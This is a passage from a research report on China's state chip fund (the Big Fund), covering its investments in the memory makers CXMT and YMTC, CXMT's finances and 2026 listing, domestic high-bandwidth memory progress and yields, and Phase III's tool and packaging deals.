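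CXMT nevertheless controls both factories, because local state investors have agreed to vote with it. Together they have 73% of the votes in Hefei and 75% in Beijing. Under Chinese company law, major decisions such as changing the registered capital normally need two thirds of the votes. The fund supplies about a quarter of each factory's equity, but it normally can't block even these decisions unless the factory's articles give it a special veto. CXMT's side of the Hefei stake also includes a good deal of city and provincial money, some of it invested through a fund that CXMT manages.

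Big Fund II's investment in Changxin Xinqiao is the best example at CXMT of the fund taking a risk that others were avoiding. In August 2022 Hefei's industrial holding company owned 49% of Changxin Xinqiao and gave it a one-year loan because CXMT was short of funds. Big Fund II must have invested after that, probably in the second half of 2023, since CXMT's board voted on financing for the factory in August 2023. DRAM prices had just hit their lowest point in years, and CXMT was heading for its largest loss. Investors who had bought shares in the parent at 2.22 yuan each in 2022 had little reason to put more money into a new factory.

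### Two board seats and no controller

CXMT declares that no one controls it. The table shows its largest shareholders and the directors they nominated, from 长鑫科技's listing announcement.

| Shareholder | Stake before listing | Stake after listing | Directors nominated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qinghui Jidian | 21.67% | 19.50% | 2 |
| Hefei city's investment company | 11.71% | 10.54% | none directly |
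| Big Fund II | 8.73% | 7.86% | 2 |
| Employee partnership | 8.37% | 7.53% | 1 |
| Anhui provincial investment group | 7.91% | 7.12% | 1 |

A staff representative and four independent directors complete the board of eleven.

Zhu's firm runs Qinghui Jidian, though it supplied only 1 million yuan of the partnership's 13.7 billion yuan in capital. The development zone supplied 51% and the city 49%. Zhu's firm casts the partnership's votes on ordinary matters at CXMT's shareholder meetings, including the appointment of directors. On major matters, such as new share issues, all three partners have to agree, and if they can't, the zone decides. Zhu and the city each choose one of the partnership's two nominees to CXMT's board.

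The Shanghai exchange asked CXMT about control twice in November 2025. CXMT argued that the city and the zone answer to different authorities and that both have promised not to seek control. Its second reply also lists every vote since the partnership became a shareholder. The partnership's two nominees disagreed once in 46 board meetings, in May 2023, when the city's nominee opposed more borrowing by the Beijing factory and Zhu supported it. That vote shows that the city can disagree with Zhu, but it is weak evidence of whether the city, the zone and the province would act separately if the central government had a strong preference.

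Before CXMT's listing, state money from the city, the zone, the province and Big Fund II had financed about 52% of its shares. CXMT stopped counting as a state-controlled company in November 2020 because none of these bodies had enough votes on its own, not because private investors had replaced them.

Big Fund II chooses more of CXMT's directors than any other investor, since the city and Zhu choose only one each through the partnership. The board can decide without shareholder approval on business and investment plans, the appointment, dismissal and pay of senior managers, and single loans worth between 20% and 50% of the company's net assets. The fund's nominees see these proposals early and can argue against them, but they need four more votes for a majority. At shareholder meetings, the fund's 8.73% was far short of the third it would have needed to block a major decision.

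### Losses until 2024, profit in 2025

| Billion yuan | Revenue | Net profit for CXMT's shareholders | Depreciation of buildings and machines | Change in CXMT's selling prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 8.3 | −8.3 | 5.2 | not given |
| 2023 | 9.1 | −16.3 | 10.6 | −44% |
| 2024 | 24.2 | −7.1 | 14.9 | +55% |
| 2025 | 61.8 | 1.9 | 24.7 | +34% |

CXMT's shareholders bore 31.8 billion yuan of its losses from 2022 to 2024. The Big Fund's share was about 3 billion yuan, well over half of what it had probably paid for its stake in the parent company. Outside investors in CXMT's factories, including the fund, bore another 5.6 billion yuan.

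In 2023 CXMT's depreciation alone was higher than its revenue. The company was starting up new production lines just as prices fell, so it was spreading the cost of more machines over chips that sold for less. It also wrote 11.5 billion yuan off its inventory, because many of its chips were now worth less than they had cost to make. A company with more debt and less equity might not have survived such a year. But depreciation uses no cash, and in 2024 CXMT's operations brought in 6.9 billion yuan in cash even though it still reported a loss.

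CXMT turned a profit in 2025, earlier than it had expected. In its December 2025 draft prospectus, it still forecast a loss attributable to shareholders of 0.6 to 1.6 billion yuan for that year and a profit in 2026 or 2027. It instead made a profit of 1.87 billion yuan, or about 5.3 billion excluding one-off items.

CXMT needed growth in volume to make a profit in 2025, but without higher prices it would still have made a loss. Revenue rose by a factor of 2.6 while prices rose by about a third, so CXMT must have sold nearly twice as much memory as in 2024. At 2024 prices, the same sales would have brought in about 46 billion yuan instead of 61.8 billion, a difference of 15.6 billion, which is more than eight times the year's profit.

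AI caused much of the price rise. Demand from AI data centres and the way the large producers divided up their capacity left too little DRAM for other buyers, so prices rose across the market. CXMT's listing announcement describes the AI share of its revenue as relatively low, so the AI boom rescued its finances mainly by raising the price of memory for phones, computers and ordinary servers.

CXMT's results grew strongly again in the first half of 2026, but the company warns that the growth may not last. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron are all adding capacity. Between 2015 and 2025, the market price of DRAM ranged from US$1.78 to US$7.89 a gigabyte.

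### The listing and the fund's return

CXMT's shares began trading on 27 July 2026. The company sold 6.69 billion new shares at 8.66 yuan each and raised 57.9 billion yuan, almost twice the 29.5 billion it had planned. Its underwriters had an option to sell 15% more, which would bring the total to 66.6 billion.

Private demand was strong by then. Members of the public who applied online received well over half of the new shares. Seven weeks earlier, the US Defense Department had included CXMT's main operating subsidiary in a new edition of its list of Chinese military companies, but this evidently didn't deter buyers. The price was 309 times CXMT's 2025 profit, or 109 times excluding one-off items, compared with about 31 for SK Hynix and 62 for Micron. Buyers must have expected much higher profits in 2026.

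The draft prospectus divides the planned 29.5 billion yuan among three projects:

- 7.5 billion for upgrading existing production lines;
- 13 billion towards an 18 billion yuan upgrade of DRAM technology;
- 9 billion for research into future DRAM.

None of the three project names mentions HBM. The prospectus's glossary defines several other kinds of DRAM, including graphics memory, but not HBM. CXMT may still have plans for HBM, which has been under US export controls since December 2024, giving a Chinese company good reason not to advertise its work on it. Better DRAM lines would also help CXMT make the dies that HBM needs. But the money raised in the listing can't be counted as raised for HBM, and the three projects don't account for any of the extra 28 billion yuan.

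Big Fund II sold nothing in the listing. Its return on paper works out as follows:

1. CXMT had 60.19 billion shares before the listing, and the fund held 8.73% of them, or 5.256 billion.
2. At 8.66 yuan each, these were worth 45.5 billion yuan.
3. The new shares brought the total to 66.88 billion, so the fund's stake fell to 7.86%, although it still had the same number of shares. If the underwriters used their whole option, it fell to 7.74%.
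4. The fund had paid about 5.0 billion yuan, so its holding was worth roughly nine times its cost after five and a half years, a gain of about 48% a year.

About 4.3 billion of the 45.5 billion comes from the shares the fund received for nothing in 2023.

The investors of February 2022 made 3.9 times their money. Alibaba's cloud company, which invested after CXMT had begun to generate cash and shortly before prices rose sharply, made 3.3 times its money in 13 months. The fund had the largest total gain because it invested early, but Alibaba's cloud company had the fastest gain and took much less risk.

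The fund's gain looks smaller once its stakes in the factories Changxin Xinqiao and Changxin Jidian are included. Those stakes have no market price. If they are worth what the fund probably paid, about 27 billion yuan, its whole investment in CXMT was worth about 73 billion yuan at the issue price, or 2.3 times its cost. To exit the factories, the fund will probably need CXMT to buy its stakes. CXMT could now pay with listed shares, as SMIC did for its Beijing plant.

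The gain on the parent's shares isn't safe yet either. The fund can't sell them until July 2029, nearly ten years after Phase II was founded, while many of the private investors can sell from July 2027. The memory market could easily weaken before the fund can sell. But even if the shares fell back to the 2.63 yuan that Alibaba paid in 2025, the fund's holding would be worth 13.8 billion yuan, almost three times its cost.

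### YMTC

YMTC, in Wuhan, mainly makes flash memory, which is too slow to supply data directly to an AI processor. According to press reports based on registry data, Phase I of the Big Fund holds 11.97% of the company and Phase II holds 11.38%. YMTC has published much less information than CXMT, so its losses and the price of each funding round are harder to establish.

Phase I helped found YMTC in 2016 with Tsinghua Unigroup and investors from Hubei province. Phase II's investment is better evidence of underwriting because it came after US restrictions had hurt the company. The US controls of October 2022 had cost YMTC the help of American engineers, and its addition to the Entity List that December made American tools even harder to get. Early in 2023, the press reported that Phase II was investing 12.9 billion yuan toward a capital increase of about 49 billion. Hubei's state investors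 supplied most of the rest.

Cambricon went on the Entity List on the same day and still sold shares that spring. But it needed only 1.67 billion yuan, and as a chip designer it could look for another foundry. YMTC needed about thirty times as much, for factories full of machines that their American makers could no longer freely service. Private investors might have put up some of that money, but it's hard to imagine them supplying all of it.

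Investors have since become more confident. YMTC's parent became a joint-stock company in September 2025, a necessary step towards a listing, and that autumn the press reported a hoped-for valuation of 200 to 300 billion yuan. At that valuation, the Big Fund's two stakes would together be worth 47 to 70 billion yuan.

YMTC is also moving into DRAM. Reuters reported in September 2025 that it was developing a way to stack DRAM dies for HBM and was considering using part of a new Wuhan factory for DRAM. The project company for that factory has registered capital of 20.7 billion yuan, according to registry data reported in the press. YMTC owns half and a Hubei state investor owns the other half, so the Big Fund's indirect interest is only about 12%. If the plan succeeds, the fund will own parts of two Chinese DRAM makers that compete for the same customers, engineers and scarce machines.

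## Making high-bandwidth memory in China

CXMT, which is partly owned by the Big Fund, began mass production of HBM3E in November 2026, according to the bank Morgan Stanley. HBM3E is one generation behind the newest HBM, and more than half of CXMT's output still fails. Huawei already sells accelerators with HBM of its own design, but it hasn't named the manufacturer. YMTC and several smaller companies are at an earlier stage. Chinese chip designers have therefore relied largely on foreign HBM, which they bought before the US controls of December 2024 or have obtained unofficially since.

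### From wafer to stack

An HBM stack consists of a base die with 8 or 12 DRAM dies on top of it, and sometimes 16. A manufacturer makes one roughly like this:

1. It prints DRAM circuits on a wafer, as for ordinary memory, but leaves space for vertical connections. This makes the dies larger than ordinary DRAM dies of the same capacity, so fewer fit on a wafer.
2. It etches thousands of holes into each die, lines them with an insulator and fills them with copper. These through-silicon vias carry data and power up and down the finished stack.
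3. It fixes the wafer to a stiff carrier and grinds away the back until the copper shows. The wafer starts out nearly 0.8 millimetres thick and ends up at about 0.05 millimetres or less, so it warps and cracks easily.
4. It tests the DRAM dies, cuts up the wafer and discards the dies that don't work.
5. It makes base dies on separate wafers or buys them from a foundry. The base die passes data between the stack and the processor, and contains circuits for testing and repair.
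6. It places the DRAM dies on the base die one after another, aligned to within a few thousandths of a millimetre. Tiny solder bumps join the vias of neighbouring dies, and resin fills the gaps.
7. It tests the finished stack hot and at full speed, then ships it to the packager that will mount it beside a processor.

Stacking dies makes heat, power supply, signal quality and yield harder to manage than in a single die (李, 2026, *华为、长鑫靠近先进存储核心地带，向三星、SK海力士发起挑战*). For example, heat from the lower dies has to pass through the upper ones, and DRAM cells lose their charge faster when hot.

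A newer method, hybrid bonding, joins copper directly to copper without solder bumps. This lets the connections sit closer together and use less power, but the surfaces must be extremely flat and the alignment even more precise. *华为定制HBM方案曝光* (王, 2026) cites an August 2026 article in which SK Hynix expects hybrid bonding to reach large-scale use one or two generations after HBM4. CXMT can therefore make today's HBM without hybrid bonding.

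### The generations from HBM2 to HBM4

A stack's bandwidth is the number of data wires times the speed of each wire, divided by eight to convert bits to bytes. For HBM3E, Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* gives 1,024 wires at up to 9.6 gigabits a second each, or 1,229 gigabytes a second in total. The table gives typical figures for each generation, but individual products differ, and some HBM4 is much faster than the standard requires.

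| Generation | Volume production from | Data wires | Gigabits a second per wire | Gigabytes a second per stack | Capacity, gigabytes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM2 | 2016 | 1,024 | 2.0–2.4 | 256–307 | 4–8 |
| HBM2E | 2020 | 1,024 | 3.2–3.6 | 410–461 | 8–16 |
| HBM3 | 2022 | 1,024 | 6.4 | 819 | 16–24 |
| HBM3E | 2024 | 1,024 | up to 9.6 | up to 1,229 | 24–36 |
| HBM4 | 2026 | 2,048 | 8 or more | 2,048 or more | 36–48 |

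The leading producers are still moving ahead. Samsung began shipping HBM4 in February 2026 and sent customers samples of its successor, HBM4E, in May, according to 许 in *三星HBM4E良率突破70%，第七代AI内存开发进入稳定阶段*. By the end of June, more than 70% of the HBM4E stacks passed reliability tests, and the industry usually regards 80% as mature. At a conference in February 2027, Samsung will present a 48-gigabyte HBM4E with wires that each run at 17 gigabits a second. With 2,048 wires, a single stack would supply about 4.4 terabytes a second, nearly as much as all the HBM in an Nvidia H200 combined.

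### CXMT's progress

CXMT's first reported HBM was HBM2, which it began mass-producing about two years earlier than expected, according to a Digitimes report cited in Tom's Hardware's *China's CXMT begins mass-producing HBM2 memory well ahead of schedule*. Wccftech reported that CXMT later sent HBM3 samples to Huawei, a step Digitimes called a precursor to large-scale manufacturing.

Large-scale production of HBM3 doesn't seem to have followed. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported on 25 November 2026 that still no Chinese maker had HBM in volume. The research firm Counterpoint divides HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026 among SK Hynix (50%), Samsung (33%) and Micron (18%), which leaves no visible share for China. CXMT had 10% of world DRAM revenue in the same quarter, so its weakness in HBM doesn't come from a lack of experience with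 DRAM.

CXMT seems to have concentrated on HBM3E instead. On 31 August, The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported that CXMT was making HBM3E in small quantities. Yim reported for Reuters the same day that Alibaba's chip unit T-Head, Cambricon and other designers were testing the memory with their processors and could use it in products in 2027 if all went well. CXMT's small-scale output was risk production, in which a manufacturer runs wafers before it or its customers have finished testing the product.

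Two people familiar with the matter gave Reuters more detail in October. In *CXMT to start AI memory production*, Popa (2026) summarised their account:

- Between 20% and 30% of CXMT's HBM3E met specifications, against about 70% at SK Hynix.
- In tests it performed more like SK Hynix's HBM3 than its HBM3E.
- CXMT had sent customers a standard design and an updated one meant to raise yield.
- It expected to begin limited production within two months.

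If speed is the only shortfall, a Chinese designer could match the H200's memory bandwidth with CXMT's HBM3E, even at HBM3 speed. An H200 has six stacks of HBM3E but runs them well below their top speed, for a total of about 4.8 terabytes a second. Six stacks at the standard HBM3 speed supply 4.9. But the people who spoke to Reuters may also have been referring to power use or heat, and Nvidia's newer accelerators have much faster memory than the H200.

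Estimates of CXMT's lag behind foreign producers depend on whether one compares start dates or performance. 快科技's *国产HBM3e内存终于量产了* (2026) puts it at about two years, roughly the gap between the foreign producers' start with HBM3E in 2024 and CXMT's in November 2026. Analysts cited by Wccftech put it at three to four years, which fits better if CXMT's product performs like the HBM3 of 2022.

### Yield estimates in December 2026

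On 3 December the Japanese broker Nomura estimated that only about 25% of CXMT's HBM passed final testing. Two days later Morgan Stanley put CXMT's HBM3E yield at about 40%, with a target of 50% to 70% by the second quarter of 2027 (林, 2026, *長鑫HBM傳量產 良率4成優於預期*).

Both banks could be right. If 40% of stacks worked after assembly and five in eight of those passed the final test, 25% of all stacks could be sold. But the banks may simply have had different contacts, and CXMT publishes no yield figure. Nomura's number is the safer guide to cost because a stack that fails its final test brings in no money. Nomura's number also falls within the range Reuters reported.

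Yields of 25% and even 40% are reasonable for a new HBM product. Samsung and SK Hynix reportedly started HBM3E production in 2024 at 10% to 20%, and analysts now put their yields at around 70%. Neither company publishes its figures (장 (2026), *中 메모리 추격 빨라졌다…CXMT, 예상 깨고 HBM3E 수율 40%*). If those figures are right, the Korean companies took up to two years to reach 70%. To meet the top of its target range, CXMT would have to reach that yield in about six months, with less access to foreign tools. The lower end, 50%, looks much more realistic.

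### What low yield costs

As a first estimate, if CXMT and SK Hynix spent the same on each stack they attempted, yields of 25% at CXMT and 70% at SK Hynix would make each working stack cost CXMT 2.8 times as much.

The table repeats this for other yields. The last two columns are only an illustration. They assume that all losses come from stacking eight layers and that each layer has the same chance of success, so the chance per layer is the eighth root of the yield.

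| Yield | Source of the estimate | Cost per good stack, 70% yield = 1 | Implied success per layer | Yield of a 12-layer stack at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Reuters, lower end | 3.5 | 82% | 9% |
| 25% | Nomura | 2.8 | 84% | 13% |
| 40% | Morgan Stanley | 1.75 | 89% | 25% |
| 70% | SK Hynix, approximate | 1.0 | 96% | 59% |

Small differences in yield per layer compound as layers are added. With 12 layers instead of eight, a producer with a 96% yield per layer still gets more than half of its stacks usable, while one with an 84% yield gets about one in eight. A company with CXMT's yields therefore has good reason to start with eight layers and make taller stacks later.

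Some of the loss comes from making the dies rather than stacking them. HardverFokusz.hu's *2026 végén indul a CXMT HBM3E tömeggyártása* (2026) mentions eight layers with 3,000 vias each, an overall yield of 20%, and figures of 30% for making the dies and 70% for the later steps. The wording is unclear, but 30% times 70% is 21%, so it most likely means that 30% of the DRAM dies are good enough and 70% of the stacks then succeed. In that case CXMT already stacks fairly well, at about 96% per layer, and mainly has to improve its dies. CXMT sells ordinary DRAM in very large numbers, so the problem would probably be in what sets HBM dies apart, such as their vias, their size and the speed they must reach. This evidence is thin, though, because it comes from a small Hungarian site and no bank or filing confirms the split.

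The cost of a good stack depends on whether the losses occur before or after stacking. To get one good eight-layer stack at an overall yield of 25%, CXMT has to make 32 DRAM dies either way. If 24 of them fail the test before stacking, it assembles one stack and uses one base die. If all 32 pass but three of the four stacks fail later, it has assembled four stacks, used four base dies and thrown away 24 working DRAM dies. Dividing the cost of making one stack by the overall yield gives the right figure in the second case but overstates the cost in the first, because no stacking work is wasted.

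CXMT can probably afford these losses at current prices. A Shenzhen broker told The Information that one unit of HBM3E, presumably a stack, now costs about US$4,000 in China, up from several hundred dollars a year earlier, according to The Next Web's *Huawei tells some clients to source their own HBM, report says* (2026). To illustrate, if an efficient producer spent US$300 on each good stack, CXMT would spend about US$840 at a yield of 25%, roughly a fifth of the broker's price. Regular customers may not pay that much, but they have strong reasons to accept high prices. Low yield therefore currently hurts CXMT's output more than its profits.

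### How much CXMT can make in 2027

Morgan Stanley expects China to produce enough HBM3E in 2027 for about 800,000 accelerators, less than a fifth of the AI chips it expects China to ship. CXMT has more than enough wafer capacity for that production. Nomura estimates CXMT's capacity at about 350,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026, up from 280,000 a year earlier.

Suppose each accelerator needs six stacks of eight dies, half of all dies end up in a working stack, and a wafer has room for 500 dies. Then making 800,000 accelerators a year would take about 154,000 wafers, or 13,000 a month. That is less than 4% of CXMT's capacity. Only some of CXMT's lines will be modern enough for HBM3E, but the shortage probably still comes more from making vias, stacking and testing than from a lack of DRAM wafers.

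The delay to CXMT's new packaging plant fits this explanation. CXMT is spending 17.1 billion yuan on a plant in Shanghai to stack and package HBM, and completion has slipped from mid-2026 to the end of the year. New plants normally take months to reach full output, so this one may not contribute much before the second half of 2027.

CXMT also has to weigh HBM against ordinary DRAM, which is scarce too. Morgan Stanley estimates that world DRAM supply falls short of demand by about 17% in 2026 and 15% in 2027. At 25% yield and the usual 3 gigabytes per die, CXMT uses up 96 gigabytes' worth of DRAM dies for every 24-gigabyte stack it can sell. A company interested only in short-term profit might put off a large move into HBM. CXMT's state shareholders may be more patient, though there is no published evidence that the Big Fund's two directors pushed for such a move.

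### Huawei's own memory

In September 2025 Huawei's rotating chairman, Xu Zhijun, announced two kinds of HBM for its Ascend 950 chips. 东方财富网's *华为将在ISSCC 2027展示自研HBM、逻辑堆叠等技术* (2026) describes both chips as already carrying Huawei's own memory:

| Chip | Memory | Capacity | Bandwidth | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | HiBL 1.0 | 128 GB | 1.6 TB a second | Reading prompts, recommendation systems |
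| Ascend 950DT | HiZQ 2.0 | 144 GB | 4 TB a second | Training, writing answers |

The division makes sense because a language model can process all the words of a prompt together. The processor reads the model's parameters once and does a lot of arithmetic with them, so slower memory is enough. To write an answer, however, it must read the parameters again for each word. For a 70-gigabyte model, each reading takes about 44 milliseconds on the 950PR and about 18 on the 950DT, compared with 15 on an H200.

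Huawei's memory is modest by HBM3E standards. HiZQ 2.0 delivers about 28 gigabytes a second for each gigabyte it stores, close to a good HBM2E stack, and HiBL 1.0 delivers only 12.5. These lower specifications make it more plausible that a Chinese factory could produce the memory, but they don't show which one.

Press reports suggest several possible HBM makers besides CXMT. In July 2024 the South China Morning Post reported that Huawei was developing HBM with XMC, a Wuhan chipmaker affiliated with YMTC, and the packagers Tongfu and JCET. Reports in 2026 focused on SwaySure, a state-controlled memory company in Shenzhen. Huawei was reportedly working with SwaySure and the government on a new DRAM factory there, according to Li (2026), in *Huawei reportedly backs 12-inch DRAM fab to reduce memory dependence*. ChinaTechNews.com's *Leaving Apple, Intel, and Nvidia in the dust* (2026) describes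 an alleged joint venture between Huawei and SwaySure and links it to HBM for Ascend, but Huawei denies the claims. If SwaySure made the memory in the Ascend 950PR and 950DT, it must have used an older line, because the new factory was still being developed in July 2026.

Some of the dies may be foreign. Huawei calls the memory self-developed, which would be true of a stack that it designed and assembled from DRAM dies made elsewhere.

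Huawei's research goes well beyond these products. In February 2027 it will present a custom HBM with 4,096 data wires, twice as many as HBM4, made by hybrid bonding five layers. Having so many wires can make up for slow memory. At 3.6 gigabits a second per wire, the speed of good HBM2E, they would carry 1.8 terabytes a second, 50% more than the fastest standard HBM3E.

Huawei bonds whole wafers and then cuts them into stacks, so it can't discard bad dies before bonding. If 90% of the dies on each wafer worked, only 59% of five-layer stacks would have no bad die, and at 80% only 33% would. Spare circuits can make some of the other stacks usable. The conference accepts only papers with measurements from real chips, so Huawei must have made some working samples. It hasn't disclosed a yield or a production date, and 王 notes that it's unclear how this design relates to the memory in the Ascend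 series.

### YMTC, XMC and the packagers

YMTC has little experience with DRAM but a lot with bonding. It makes flash memory by bonding a wafer of memory cells to a wafer of control circuits, a method it calls Xtacking. According to South Korean media reports cited by 林, Samsung and SK Hynix have recently licensed this technology for their own flash memory, and Beijing has drafted export controls on it. If these reports are right, YMTC has one skill that later HBM generations will need and that its Korean rivals are willing to pay for. It still has to make good DRAM dies, and as far as is publicly known, its HBM work is still at the development stage that Reuters reported in 2025.

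XMC also specialises in bonding wafers. In 2024 it invited bids to equip an HBM line planned to produce about 3,000 wafers a month. That is small compared with CXMT's total capacity but nearly a quarter of the 13,000 wafers a month in the calculation above. There is no reliable public evidence that XMC has shipped HBM from the line.

Packaging companies can stack the DRAM dies or mount finished stacks beside a processor. Mounting is closer to their usual business. In May 2024 Reuters reported that CXMT had developed HBM samples with Tongfu. JCET offers packaging that joins processors and HBM, but has not announced its own HBM stacks.

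The Big Fund owns shares in most of these companies, but not in Huawei or, as far as is known, SwaySure.

| Company | HBM by early December 2026 | Big Fund ownership |
|---|---|---|
| CXMT | HBM3E: samples with several designers, reported mass production since November | Phase II: 7.86% of the parent after listing, about a quarter of two factory companies |
| Huawei | Own design shipping in Ascend 950, manufacturer unnamed; five-layer design at research stage | None known |
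| SwaySure | DRAM factory with Huawei reported; no HBM shipments known | None known |
| YMTC | In development | Phases I and II: about 23% together |
| XMC | Line planned in 2024; no shipments known | Indirect, through the YMTC group |
| Tongfu | Reported work on CXMT's samples | Phase I, after selling part of its stake |
| JCET | Joins HBM to processors; no stacks of its own announced | Phase I, a small stake since it sold most of its shares in 2024 |

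CXMT is by far the fund's most important HBM investment, but the fund made most of that investment before CXMT had any HBM3E to sell. The money paid for DRAM factories, and CXMT's later HBM work builds on them.

### Stockpiled and unofficial foreign HBM

Chinese companies bought large amounts of foreign HBM before the United States restricted its export to China. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in April 2025 that Huawei had stockpiled 13 million stacks, enough for about 1.6 million of its Ascend 910C accelerators at eight stacks each. Nobody outside Huawei can check this figure, but a stockpile of that size would explain how the company kept shipping accelerators after the restrictions while no Chinese producer was making HBM in volume.

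The stock now seems to be running low, or to be too old for new chips. Huawei has told some customers that its next flagship, the Ascend 960DT, will run largely on Samsung and SK Hynix memory, and has asked some of them to find the memory themselves, according to The Next Web's summary of a report by The Information. This also suggests that Huawei doesn't expect its own HBM or CXMT's to be plentiful enough or fast enough.

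Unofficial supply is expensive and unreliable. Six stacks at US$4,000 each cost a designer US$24,000, not including the processor, and many arrive cracked or warped. The amount that gets through is unknown. TechRadar pointed out that The Information's account relies heavily on anonymous dealers and reports no shipment volumes or seizures. Samsung and SK Hynix say they comply with export rules, and SK Hynix says it has not supplied Huawei since 2020.

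The rise in price is better evidence of scarcity than any single dealer's story, because chip designers' prices also rose. Popa reported that in September 2026 Huawei, Cambricon, MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX raised the prices of their AI chips by 20% to 50% as memory costs rose.

Past accelerator sales are a poor measure of China's ability to make memory, because they included chips built with foreign HBM. They are a poor measure of SMIC's ability to make dies for a similar reason, since some of the dies came from TSMC. Foreign HBM also let designers sell chips and earn money while CXMT was still learning to make HBM. If the stock of foreign HBM runs out before CXMT's Shanghai plant reaches full output, 2027 could be harder for Chinese designers than 2025 was, even though China will be making far more HBM.

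## Equipment and packaging investments, and what export controls prevent money from buying

By 2024 a Chinese chipmaker could often raise the money for a factory but could not buy all the machines it needed. Big Fund III therefore set up large sub-funds for tools, materials and packaging. These sub-funds have announced few deals so far, and some are unrelated to AI chips.

### Why Phase III turned to tools and packaging

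Phase I put 60% to 70% of its money into chip manufacturing and only about 1% each into equipment and materials, according to TrendForce's *China's "Big Fund III" Invested RMB 450 Million in Semiconductor Equipment* (2025). Sayari cites a broker's figure of 67% for manufacturing, within that range. At those shares, equipment and materials together received less than 3 billion of Phase I's 138.7 billion yuan. Guotou Jixin, Phase III's sub-fund for equipment and materials, has 71 billion yuan, about 25 times as much, nearly all of it from Phase III.

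Huaxin Dingxin, the sub-fund for packaging and chip IP, is larger, with registered capital of 93.1 billion yuan. A December 2025 filing by the chip-design company VeriSilicon confirms that Sino IC Capital, the Big Fund's original manager, runs it. Together the two sub-funds have been promised 164 billion yuan, equal to a little under half of Phase III's registered capital. The known deals use only a small part of that money.

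A wafer goes through hundreds of steps, and a factory that lacks a machine for one of them can't finish a chip. Investing more in the factory doesn't help if no supplier may legally sell it that machine. Investing in a Chinese toolmaker might help, because a new tool earns little until a chipmaker has tested it for months and ordered more. An employee of the packager Forehope told 中国证券报 in 2026 that worries about supply and the growth of Chinese factories were giving domestic toolmakers more chances to prove their machines.

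Packaging can make up for some of the weaknesses in SMIC's process. At 0.15 defects per square centimetre, 41% of six-square-centimetre dies work. If a designer splits the circuit into two dies of three square centimetres each, 64% of them work, so the same wafer supplies over 50% more complete processors, before any losses in packaging. The packager has to join these smaller dies, known as chiplets, so closely that they behave like one.

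Phase III's largest known investment is still its stake in SMIC South, which it agreed to buy directly. TrendForce's *China's Big Fund Phase III Backs IC Substrate Maker AKM Meadville* (2026) describes Phase III as investing in chip companies only through other funds, but the SMIC South agreement came days before that article appeared.

### The known deals

| Company | Sub-fund | Terms | Product | Use in AI chips |
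|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuojing Jianke | Guotou Jixin | up to 450 million yuan for 12.71% | Machines that bond wafers and dies | Future HBM and stacked processors |
| Anhui Juhe Microelectronics | Huaxin Dingxin | 18%, price undisclosed | Substrates and packaging for chiplets | Likely |
| Tiansui Xinyuan | Huaxin Dingxin | 300 million yuan for 31.58% | Designs for camera and display chips | None directly |
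| AKM Meadville (Xiamen) | Guotou Jixin | undisclosed | Substrates and circuit boards | Possible |
| Nantong Crystal | Guotou Jixin | 25%, price undisclosed | Synthetic quartz for photomasks | Indirect, as for all chips |

Guotou Jixin has also invested in Quartecs. Phase III's investments in AI processors go through a different vehicle. TrendForce reported that the National AI Fund had bought a stake in Shanghai Oriental Chip Computing, which designs high-performance processors. The purchase makes it more likely that the National AI Fund is Phase III's AI computing arm.

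Anhui Juhe and AKM Meadville both make substrates, the small multilayer boards under a packaged chip. A substrate supplies the chip with power and connects its fine wiring to the coarser wiring of the server's circuit board. Large accelerators need large substrates, which bend when heated and can break the connections. TrendForce, citing the Chinese trade site ijiwei, describes Anhui Juhe as one of the few independent Chinese companies able to package chiplets in volume, but the article doesn't name its customers or give its output. AKM Meadville is the more established of the two, with registered capital of 4.5 billion yuan, though its products go mainly into phones, cars and other electronics.

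Nantong Crystal supplies synthetic quartz, which DQ India's *China's Big Fund Phase III invests in lithographic material related company* describes as the core raw material for photomasks, the plates that carry the circuit pattern in a lithography machine. A Chinese source of quartz protects factories against a cut in supply but doesn't let them print finer circuits.

### A purchase with a money-back clause

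The Tiansui Xinyuan deal is a poor example of the state taking risks for AI. VeriSilicon created the company in October 2025 to buy Zhudian Semiconductor, the Shanghai business of the American firm Pixelworks. The agreement lets Tiansui Xinyuan spend the investors' money only on the purchase, so the money goes to Zhudian's previous owners and adds no packaging capacity. VeriSilicon designs AI chips for customers, but the deal could help that work only by making VeriSilicon stronger.

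The exit terms also leave Huaxin Dingxin with little equity risk:

1. From 12 to 36 months after the deal closes, VeriSilicon can offer to buy the investors out.
2. If they still hold shares after 36 months, they can demand cash within 90 days. VeriSilicon must then repay what they invested plus 8% simple interest a year.
3. The investors can instead ask for VeriSilicon shares or convertible bonds worth the appraised value of their stake.

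After exactly three years, VeriSilicon would owe Huaxin Dingxin 372 million yuan for its 300 million yuan investment. The fund can take that cash if Zhudian does badly, or ask for the appraised value if it does well. The fund's main risk is that VeriSilicon can't pay, so the deal is closer to a loan with a share in the profits than to underwriting.

### Earlier holdings

The Big Fund owned shares in toolmakers long before Phase III. Phase I invested in NAURA, which makes etching, deposition and cleaning machines, and in Empyrean, which makes software for designing and checking circuits. Empyrean matters directly to Chinese AI chip designers because it offers a domestic alternative to foreign design software. In May 2025 the US told the leading suppliers of such software to stop selling it to China, then withdrew the order in July.

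Phase I is now selling some of these stakes. *China's Big Fund Plans USD421 Million Sell-Off in Chip Firms* (Wei, 2025) reports that in November 2025 it planned to sell shares worth over 3 billion yuan in the chipmaker Yandong Microelectronics and in Piotech, a maker of deposition machines and the parent of Tuojing Jianke. *China's 'Big Fund' Trims Chip Stakes as Early Investments Mature* (Caixin, 2026) describes further sales, including shares in the chip designer Anlogic. Phase I planned the Piotech sale two months after Phase III's sub-fund had arranged to invest in Tuojing Jianke. Both decisions make sense, since Piotech was established and its subsidiary had hardly any sales.

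### Solder bumps and hybrid bonding

Tuojing Jianke's machines are meant for a later kind of HBM than CXMT makes today. Current HBM uses solder bumps, which tolerate slightly uneven surfaces because molten solder flows to fill the gaps. But each joint adds height, and the resin between the dies conducts heat poorly.

Hybrid bonding does without both:

1. The manufacturer covers each surface with an insulator and sets copper pads into it.
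2. It polishes the surfaces until they are flat to within a few nanometres, leaving the copper very slightly lower than the insulator.
3. It cleans the surfaces, treats them with plasma, aligns them and presses them together. The insulators stick to each other at room temperature.
4. It heats the stack. Copper expands more than the insulator, so the pads on both sides meet and fuse.

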